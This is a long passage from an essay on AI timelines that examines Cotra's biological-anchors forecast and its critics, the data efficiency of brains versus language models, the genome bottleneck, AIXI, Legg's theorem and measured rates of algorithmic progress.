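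Nobody knew which horizon was right, and Cotra called this her biggest uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights after each batch of examples, and in decades of use it had not become much better at learning from little data. So she expected developers to use this slow method to train a network that had its own, faster way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar, and a generation had to pass before slightly better learning could lead to more offspring.

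She also listed reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward behaviour that is likely to pay off later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on single steps of reasoning and chain those steps together. And skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

#### Worms and genomes

The evolution anchor counts from the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra supposes that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might do 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they would do 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's human population does nearly as much, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the animals' total comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Some later accounts give 10⁴⁵, but that is not her figure.

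Most of those worms were not our ancestors, and the sum leaves out the world they lived in, which a computer would also have to simulate. But engineers could search far more efficiently than evolution did. Population sizes depended on the food supply rather than on what an efficient search required, and animals survived through luck about as often as through ability. Cotra saw little reason to think that people would need the full amount, and used the anchor mainly to cover the high end of the range.

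The genome anchor combines a long horizon with far fewer weights. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and evolution searched among genomes rather than among settings of the brain's synapses. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network. She calculated that if they could, then for about $2 million they could train a machine to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as people do, and somebody would probably have done it already. Byrnes rejects the comparison because he thinks the genome corresponds to the code of a learning algorithm, which programmers write, rather than to the weights that training adjusts.

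#### The factor of a thousand

The table gives 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor, 10,000 times the original estimate. Cotra first multiplied that estimate by about 1,000 because AI systems already used far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, and human-made products tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She then cut off the low end of the range because companies could already afford training runs of that size and none had produced a transformative model. This moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

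Byrnes thinks the comparison with manufactured products counts the inefficiency of human technology twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer chip, and a chip that did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might use 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Multiplying by another 1,000 because artificial things are inefficient would imply a brain simulation that needed 200 megawatts.

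As with running compute, Byrnes thinks the estimate should be divided rather than multiplied. Some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round and round, and a programmer who understood one could replace it with a sine function in one line of code. Byrnes expects many such savings to bring training below 10²⁴ FLOP after a few years of improvement.

He is right about the double counting, but only if developers use the brain's algorithm. With any other method, Carlsmith's estimate can't be used to work out how much experience a machine needs, and that experience accounts for most of Cotra's factor. Her forecast was about the methods of 2020, so the two of them were largely answering different questions.

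### How the anchors became a date

Cotra turned an amount of computing into a year by estimating when somebody could afford it. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, she assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, down to a limit, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Together with the anchors, these assumptions gave a chance of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

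In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) looked back at this forecast. The forecast had anticipated the growth in spending and the fall in prices quite well, which was impressive when GPT-3 was the most advanced model. But it put yearly efficiency gains at about 30%, and a later estimate puts them at about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a difference of more than 200-fold, and the error about efficiency alone accounts for a factor of about 65.

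Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image recognition. Researchers found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because AlexNet's task was narrow and many people had worked on it directly. Even the unadjusted rate, a gain of about 70% a year, would have been much too low. Alexander's explanation is that matching an old result is an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced systems still have many. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

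Correcting the inputs moves the date to about 2030. John Crox got this result in 2025 by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's later model, which also lets AI speed up research. Nobody in Alexander's account reran Cotra's own model. The original forecast gave less than a 10% chance to a date that early. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, had warned that Cotra would be overconfident if she used single values for such uncertain rates.

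GPT-6 Astra offers a rough check on the anchors. Training it with 2020 algorithms would have taken between 7 × 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, depending on how fast algorithms improved after that. If Astra is the onset of AGI, the requirement was in roughly the lowest third of Cotra's range. This result is within the range of the brain comparisons, but that range spanned so many factors of ten that almost any outcome would have fallen within it.

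Alexander, by contrast, concludes that Cotra's short horizon is ruled out, because AI got past it without becoming AGI. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. By his account, models had long passed tasks that take people seconds and were close to tasks that take a full day. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. But METR measures how long a task a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training. Developers train language models mostly by having them predict the next token, which gives feedback at once, and then reward them for completing longer tasks. If anything, the fact that such models can complete tasks that take people about a day favours the short horizon.

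### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but that nobody would predict AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to forecast AGI from the brain's computing. Evolution and AI researchers use such different methods, he argued, that we can infer almost nothing about what the researchers will need from what evolution used.

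He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. If the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, thousands of people would spend the decades before then looking for something better, and they would probably find it. So he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, though he wouldn't name a year.

Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, written when he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, argues that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra never made. She asked when developers could afford to build AGI by training one enormous network with old methods, but did not claim that they would build it that way. Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper limit on the date. That is a good defence of the report, but readers commonly took 2050 as a best guess, and Cotra had called it her median.

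Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but his reason, that a new method would upset the calculation, has held up less well. Alexander finds no change that large since 2020, only faster progress along the same lines. He counts the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 as a bend in the trend. Some of his critics think they were exactly the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind, since models began to improve by working longer on each problem instead of by getting bigger. GPT-5 gives the critics some support, because it needed a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. But Astra's run was about fifty times the size of GPT-4's, so reasoning has not ended the demand for training compute.

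Spotting the biggest error in the forecast also required no insight into brains. Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had noticed that an elaborate model could depend on one or two trends, and that Cotra had based one of them on a single paper. Yudkowsky's general warning still applies to the anchors. Averaging six guesses reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the anchors were six different theories, and averaging them won't help if none of them is the true explanation.

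### Why people need so little data

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra calculates would take a person about 3,000 years to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the computer game StarCraft, while a professional player needs a few years of practice. Language models have since trained on even more text. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the number of words a child may hear by the early teens, which is around 100 million.

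This comparison is a little unfair, because a language model learns dozens of languages, law and organic chemistry, and no person learns all of that. Learning grammar alone takes far less text. In a 2023 competition called BabyLM, researchers trained models on no more than 100 million words, and the best of them beat models trained on trillions of words on some tests of grammar. But GPT-3 was trained on more text about almost every subject than any person has read, and it was much less useful than a person in nearly any job.

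#### Evolution as earlier training

Babies are born with brains shaped by evolution. If evolution did much of the learning in advance, then a person's childhood is best compared to the short period in which a language model, already trained on the internet, adapts to a new task, which can take only a handful of examples. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* supports part of this idea with simulations. Simulated evolution chose the starting weights of networks that then learned in the ordinary way, and the evolved networks learned better from less data.

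However, evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. Storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take more than 100,000 genomes, so most of those strengths must come from experience or from simple rules of growth. Evolution also couldn't have prepared anyone for chess, algebra or driving. It may have provided a good way of learning and some helpful expectations about space, objects and other people, which would be enough to make the lifetime anchor misleading. Someone might need much more than 10²⁴ FLOP to rediscover those things by trial and error, but wouldn't need the extra computing if they could write them down.

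#### Large brains with little training

Another explanation is that brains are very large for the amount of experience they get, and larger networks learn more from each example. A person with 10¹⁴ synapses who has lived a billion seconds, or about 32 years, has 100,000 synapses for every second of life. AI developers instead train fairly small networks on vast amounts of text, because text has been cheap and large networks are expensive to run.

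But size doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In the formula from the 2022 study of scaling laws, one part of a model's error shrinks as the network grows, and another part shrinks only with more data. By that formula, even an infinitely large network would need about 140 billion tokens to predict text as well as GPT-3 did with 300 billion. A child hears about a thousandth of that. The formula is based on networks much smaller than a brain that were trained on each piece of text about once, so it may not hold at such extremes. If it is even roughly right, making today's networks as big as brains would reduce the data they need by only about half.

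Brains may also learn more from each experience by doing more computing on it. If a child's brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word the child hears by the early teens, about 4,000 times what GPT-3 used per token in training. Much of this computing goes into seeing and moving. But people also think over what they have heard and replay it in sleep, while GPT-3 processed most of its text only once.

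#### A better algorithm

Byrnes thinks the main reason is the learning algorithm, and that an algorithm that works like the brain's would need about as much data as a brain does, whatever hardware it runs on. Cotra agrees that people seem to use something better than gradient descent. A person who makes a mistake can often work out which belief was wrong and change only that one, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. She doubted that researchers could design an equally good method by hand, so she expected training to discover one.

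Better methods can greatly reduce how much experience a program needs. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from two hours of play each and on average scored higher than human testers. It performed about as well as an earlier DeepMind program that had needed some 500 times as much experience. EfficientZero learned to predict what each game would do next and planned with those predictions, so it used more computing on less data. This result counts against the idea that large gains in data efficiency require evolution, though Atari games are simple and give frequent points, and nobody has shown a 500-fold reduction for a complex job such as running a restaurant.

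#### Richer data

Perhaps people don't learn from less data than large language models do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Children can also act on the world to see what happens, and adults correct them and answer their questions.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues in Brenden Lake's group at New York University tested part of this by training a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one small child had worn on his head. The network had no built-in knowledge of language, but given a word, it picked the matching picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So ordinary experience contains enough information for a simple learner to pick up some words. The network still learned far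 less than the child, although the recordings covered only about 1% of his waking hours.

The number of bytes alone is a weak argument, because most of what we see hardly changes from one moment to the next. People who are blind from birth take in none of those 10¹⁵ bytes, yet they learn to talk and reason about as well as anyone else. Interaction and teaching are more likely to explain how people learn so much. If they are the main explanation, developers could give a machine the same advantages with simulations, robots or conversations, and machines would lack good experience more than computing.

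These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different hardware requirements. A better algorithm could bring the requirement down towards the lifetime anchor in a single step. If evolution supplied most of the advantage, researchers have to find many separate expectations themselves or use computing to search for them. The 500-fold gain on Atari and people's ability to learn algebra make it hard to believe that evolved knowledge explains everything, but we can't tell from either how much of the remaining gap one algorithm could close.

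### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and other cognitive and computer scientists argued in 2024 that no realistic amount of computing would be enough to learn human-like behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they imagine an engineer who has every possible machine-learning method and as much perfect data on human behaviour as she can use. She must find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might slightly more often than chance would. They set out to prove that no method can do this in a reasonable time.

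The proof connects the engineer's task to NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find, such as the best-known scheduling puzzles. Any efficient method for her task could be turned into an efficient method for every problem in NP, with some use of random numbers. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, the computing she needs would grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations her program has to handle, and building more data centres would hardly help.

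The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof relies on an assumption it doesn't justify. The result holds only if the engineer's method must cope with a very broad range of possible data, including data constructed to hide a hard puzzle. Human behaviour is only one source of data, and it may be much easier to learn. For example, no efficient learner could predict a stream of well-encrypted messages, but this doesn't make ordinary conversation unpredictable.

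Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour that is precise enough to show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to account for the learner's built-in preferences, since real learning systems favour some explanations over others, and those they favour may suit human behaviour well. Neither seems likely to be possible soon.

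His objection is convincing. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, after a practical amount of training. This doesn't strictly refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get larger, and van Rooij and her colleagues regard existing systems as poor imitations of human thought. But because the theorem concerns only that growth, it could not provide a FLOP figure for a mind of human size even if the proof were repaired. It does establish that no method learns everything efficiently, which fits Pinker's point that a learner has to assume something in advance.

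## How short the algorithm could be

The main argument for a simple core, as Byrnes makes it, is that the design of the brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome. The limit this puts on the algorithm's length depends on how much information the genome can hold and what else it has to specify.

Human DNA contains about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits to record:

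3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits = 775 megabytes

That is roughly the capacity of an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* points out. Most of the sequence can change without harm. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves 8.2% of it, and a 2023 comparison of 240 mammals put the share at 10.7% or more. The working part would then hold about 64 to 83 megabytes. Even that is a little too high, because three base pairs take 6 bits, but within a gene they encode only one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes 4.4 bits.

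Nobody knows how much of this describes the brain, since most genes active there also do work elsewhere. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, John Carmack, a game programmer who left Meta in December 2022 to work on AGI, puts the brain's share at about 40 megabytes. He doesn't explain the figure, but it fits the estimates of the working part.

### The genomic bottleneck

A list of the human brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so naming a target for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calls this the "genomic bottleneck". The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room to list all its connections, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

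For a large brain, the genome can supply only rules for growing the connections, and these rules can be very short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, although a grid is a very simple structure.

The argument so far fits the view that intelligence has a simple core, but Zador thinks animals owe most of their abilities to inborn wiring, not to a clever learning algorithm that engineers have yet to discover. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. An animal that functions well from the start is more likely to live long enough to breed.

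So the genome limits the combined length of the learning algorithm and everything else that is inborn, but we can't tell from its size how much of that length each takes up. Zador's examples also fit people less well than other animals, because, as he accepts, we spend longer learning than perhaps any other species.

#### Growing a network from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much inborn skill a small genome can carry. They trained a large network on a task, then trained a much smaller one, standing in for the genome, to produce the large network's weights. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them. They alternated between the two kinds of training until the large network's weights both worked well and were easy to generate.

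| Task | Compression | Performance before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% when fully trained) |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% when fully trained) |
| BeamRider, an Atari game | about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as when fully trained |
| Making a simulated animal run | 4.9-fold | close to its final level |

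Guessing would get 10% of the digits or photographs right, so these networks inherited a lot of skill. But on the photographs they started higher up the normal learning curve and then followed it, so they learned no faster than usual. Inherited skill like this would help explain the spider, but a simple core would have to be a better way of learning, which the experiment didn't produce.

The compression is also well below 600,000-fold. Larger networks may compress further, because the method's minimum genome size grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

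*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) studies a network made of copies of one module. In one task, the network had to report whether the last *n* digits of a stream contained an odd or even number of ones. With 80 neurons in each module and *n* up to 40, ordinary training has to adjust about 240,000 connections between the modules. When a small network generated those connections instead, the number of values to train hardly grew as the researchers added modules. The task is very simple, but the result suggests how evolution could enlarge a brain without lengthening the genome much.

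### What the genome leaves out

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The genome runs on a living cell, where physics makes proteins fold and chemicals spread without any instructions. A computer program would need instructions for whichever of these processes it relied on. Quoting the size of the genome is therefore a bit like counting one line of code that calls a huge library, without counting the library.

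An answer to this objection comes from the theory of description length. Moving a program from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. For the genome, the translator could be a simulation of the chemistry in a cell. The laws of physics are short, so the simulation might be short too, but it would be far too slow to be practical. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

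The genome is therefore good evidence that a short program for a human-level learner exists, but only weak evidence that a short program could also be practical. To write a practical program, someone would have to work out what the neurons compute and leave out how they grow. The result could easily be shorter than the genome, because much of the genome deals with building, feeding and repairing cells. Nobody has done this, so we don't know how much shorter it could be.

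The egg cell also contributes inherited machinery, but that machinery probably contains no information specific to intelligence, since yeast cells have much of it too.

The genome argument also applies only to the learner, not to what it learns. Because the genome can't specify every synapse, *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's organisation must vary from person to person.

### Is the cortex one algorithm?

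In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that areas differ mainly in what they are connected to. If he was right, a description of one small patch would cover most of the cortex.

Jacob Cannell argues for this view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. His best evidence is an experiment that Jitendra Sharma and colleagues published in 2000. They redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people navigate by clicking and listening for the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in cortex that normally handles vision.

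These results show that a patch of cortex can process input from another sense. They are weaker evidence that any patch could learn to plan or to speak. The ferrets were also newborn, and the same surgery might have much less effect in an adult.

The cortex isn't perfectly uniform either. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared a visual area of the mouse cortex with one that helps plan movements. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other cells, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one area. This would fit a common design with different settings in each area, and the settings would make the description longer.

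Another difficulty for the idea of a short algorithm is that specialised brain areas appear in the same places in almost everyone, which looks like the result of a detailed inborn plan. Cannell admits that this seems to favour a view like Pinker's. But a general learner could produce the same map if the nerves from the eyes and ears always arrived at the same places.

The evidence on faces is mixed. Zador cites a finding that monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw any. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-recognising patches of cortex and tended to look at hands instead.

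The regions outside the cortex probably add more to the description. Cannell's own diagram of the brain has five other main systems, including the basal ganglia, which he thinks learn to control the cortex, and the hippocampus, which stores recent memories. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted cells from across the human brain into more than 3,000 types. They found great variety in the regions near the spinal cord, which evolved early.

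A machine may not need all of them. In 2014 Chinese doctors described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum, which normally holds most of the brain's neurons. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech slightly, but she was married and had a child. Byrnes thinks many of the old regions supply drives such as hunger and curiosity, and a machine would have no use for hunger. The evidence as a whole suggests a few interacting learning systems with some inborn guidance. That could easily fit into tens of megabytes, but it is more complicated than a single rule repeated everywhere.

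### The code of existing AI

Language models already show that a short program can acquire a great deal of skill. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published about 200 lines of Python that train and run a tiny language model without a machine-learning library. The program contains the whole learning algorithm, although it learns only to invent plausible names.

Karpathy's larger project, nanochat, uses about 8,000 lines of code to produce a simple chatbot. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes notes that training nanochat cost $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He guesses that better training text accounts for a factor of eight in this 600-fold saving.

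A language model's code can be far smaller than the weights it learns. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the code that defines and trains such a network can fit in about 600 lines, or 24 kilobytes. The same network trained on random letters would learn nothing useful.

The companies with the best models have much more code than this, which they need to prepare data, set practice tasks and keep thousands of chips in use. But the core procedure is short even in the largest training runs. So even if we knew that AGI's code was short, we couldn't conclude that AGI would run on a gaming GPU.

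#### Two guesses

Carmack expects AGI to take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. By his count, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. He bases his estimate partly on the genome and partly on existing AI systems like GPT-3, whose core code is only thousands of lines long.

The genome alone doesn't support such a low number. At 40 characters a line, Carmack's 40 megabytes for the brain would be a million lines, while 30,000 lines would take only 1.2 megabytes. He says the brain's part of the DNA is "not tightly coded", which may well explain the difference, but the comparison with GPT-3 is the better argument. If GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, the core of its training program may already be within his range.

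François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks AGI may turn out to need even less code, fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge, according to Summify's *François Chollet*. That page summarizes his Y Combinator interview, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. His company, Ndea, is trying to replace neural networks with the shortest programs that explain the data. The system would build new programs from a growing library of pieces it had already learned, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

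The 10,000 lines don't include that library, which could be enormous. Chollet gives his own approach only a 10 to 15% chance of success. Both men run companies that are betting on this kind of program, so their guesses are informed but not neutral.

### Perfect learners that nobody can run

Mathematicians can define an ideal learner in a single line. Ray Solomonoff published a method in 1964 for predicting the next digit of any sequence. It considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output begins with the digits seen so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

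M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

chance that the next digit is 1 = M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x)

Suppose the digits so far are 010101... If a 20-bit program prints that pattern forever and a 40-bit program prints the same digits and then changes to zeros, the method gives the first about a million times as much weight. It therefore assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing. The method also learns quickly. If a program of K bits generates the data, the squared errors of all the method's predictions add up to at most about 0.35K, however long the sequence is.

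In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. At step k it chooses:

aₖ = arg max Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

Here a is an action, x is what the agent then perceives, r is the reward included in that perception, and m is the last step. The final sum covers every program q that would have responded to the agent's actions with exactly those perceptions. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward and gives simpler explanations of the world more weight.

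No computer can run either method, because calculating their sums requires knowing whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps, so a decision takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. GPT-6 Astra's training run took about 2⁹⁰ operations. That is enough for one decision if the programs are at most 90 bits long, about 11 characters of text, and each runs for a single step. Cannell says AIXI has no intelligence in any practical sense.

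Practical versions search a much smaller set of programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that used only one family of predictors based on recent history. It learned to play noughts and crosses and simplified poker, and to some extent Pac-Man.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a more recent attempt. The system searches for short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and uses pattern detectors to guide the search. It solves 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. The detectors make the system's own program longer, but without such guidance the search would take far too long.

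### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, a student of Hutter's who later co-founded DeepMind, concluded in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no method computers can run could be as simple and general as Solomonoff's. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he measures a sequence's complexity by its description length.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each binary digit in the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore be at least about *n* bits long. Legg also shows that slightly more than *n* bits are enough.

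The theorem doesn't rule out a simple core, because it is about learning every sequence, including those built to defeat the learner. A short predictor can still learn many sequences that are much more complex than it is. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn to continue any repeating block, even one of a billion random digits. The complexity comes from the data, as it does for a language model.

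Legg also proves that the troublesome sequences take a very long time to generate. If a program can produce the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for every *n* beyond some point, then one small, fixed predictor will learn the sequence. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is roughly 2⁴⁰⁰. No natural process could therefore have spent 2ⁿ steps on the *n*th digit beyond about the 400th. So the theorem allows for a short program that can learn any regularity our world can produce.

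The small predictor in this proof is too slow to use in practice. After *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps in all. By the 44th digit, a single prediction takes about as many operations as Astra's training run.

A faster predictor can't avoid all the difficult cases. Legg points out that his argument still works if complexity includes running time, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. For any predictor with limited computing, someone with slightly more can generate a sequence it fails to predict. People have the same weakness and are still generally intelligent. Whether a short, fast learner can cope with the real world depends on which regularities the world contains, which the theorem doesn't cover.

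Legg also showed that once *n* passes a limit, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working from a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. He concluded that developing very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental, as the development of language models has. But someone can discover a good algorithm by experiment without being able to prove how general it is.

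### Trading length for time and memory

Chess shows how program length, memory and running time can be traded for one another. A very short program could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end, but in practice it would never finish choosing its first move. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, people have computed the results in advance and stored them in tables. The most compact set fills about 18 terabytes, and a program can use it to look up the best move almost instantly. Practical chess programs use more code than the exhaustive search and much less memory than the tables.

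Karpathy's 200-line program is very short but also very slow. Plain Python might perform ten million operations a second. At that speed, it would take more than 100,000 years to do the computation that nanochat's training does in three hours on eight H100s. The millions of lines in machine-learning libraries and chip software exist largely to make the same mathematics run faster.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity in the 1970s that includes running time:

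Levin complexity = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

By this measure, making a program a million times faster offsets only 20 extra bits of length, less than three characters of text. No formula guarantees that so small an addition can produce such a speedup. But two programs can be almost the same length and differ enormously in the hardware they need, as the school method of multiplication and Karatsuba's method do for very long numbers.

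Byrnes's argument depends on an algorithm that is both short and fast. Today's language models are evidence that the code can be short, and AIXI shows that it can be even shorter if running time doesn't matter. Only the brain suggests that a fairly short learning algorithm can also reach human level using about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from experience.

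## Whether efficiency comes in many small steps or a few large ones

If someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as the brain, the compute needed to train AGI could fall in one step to about a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra used. By some estimates, language models have already become thousands of times more efficient. Their history offers some evidence on whether gains that large come from single discoveries or many small ones.

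### Measuring the gain

Cotra based her rate of progress mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer designs until each was as accurate as AlexNet. The designs that set successive records needed 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and, in 2019, 44 times less computing than AlexNet. No design improved on the previous record by more than a factor of about four.

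Small choices can change such results a good deal. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped training there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard samples of text. They fitted a formula to the results:

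prediction error = A ÷ (effective size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

In this formula, effective size is the number of weights multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate every year, and effective data works the same way. On this basis, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months (95% range roughly 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold gain a year. But because the formula assumes steady growth, it would produce a smooth curve even if all the progress had come in two jumps.

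Continuing the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Parker Whitfill later pointed out that the formula treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI accepts that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

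*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a common scale, gives higher figures.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, text, with the range updated later | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
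| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The direct comparisons use so few models that the researchers behind them call the method quite unreliable. The older estimates mostly leave out training after the first stage, such as rewarding a model for correct answers, but Epoch AI's guess includes it.

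### Catching up with an earlier record

Some of the highest figures measure how quickly developers can match a record someone else has set. One estimate in Epoch AI's survey has a median of 16-fold a year. Catching up is easier than setting a record, partly because a small model can learn from the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

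Newer models also get more practice on the kinds of questions that appear in tests, and the previous record holder may have been trained inefficiently. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, because the two companies differed in how efficiently they trained their models. If that gap were counted as a month of progress, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold in a year, or about 240 million times.

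Rates of catching up are useful for estimating how soon other people could afford an AGI after the first one, but they are a poor guide to when the first will arrive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. The compute needed for a fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

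The best model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the whole field were worth only a 7.5-fold increase. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, to its compute. However, their formula treats a better method as equally helpful at every scale, so if a method works much better in large training runs, that benefit may be counted as an effect of compute alone.

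### Two changes that may explain most of it

If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't very different.

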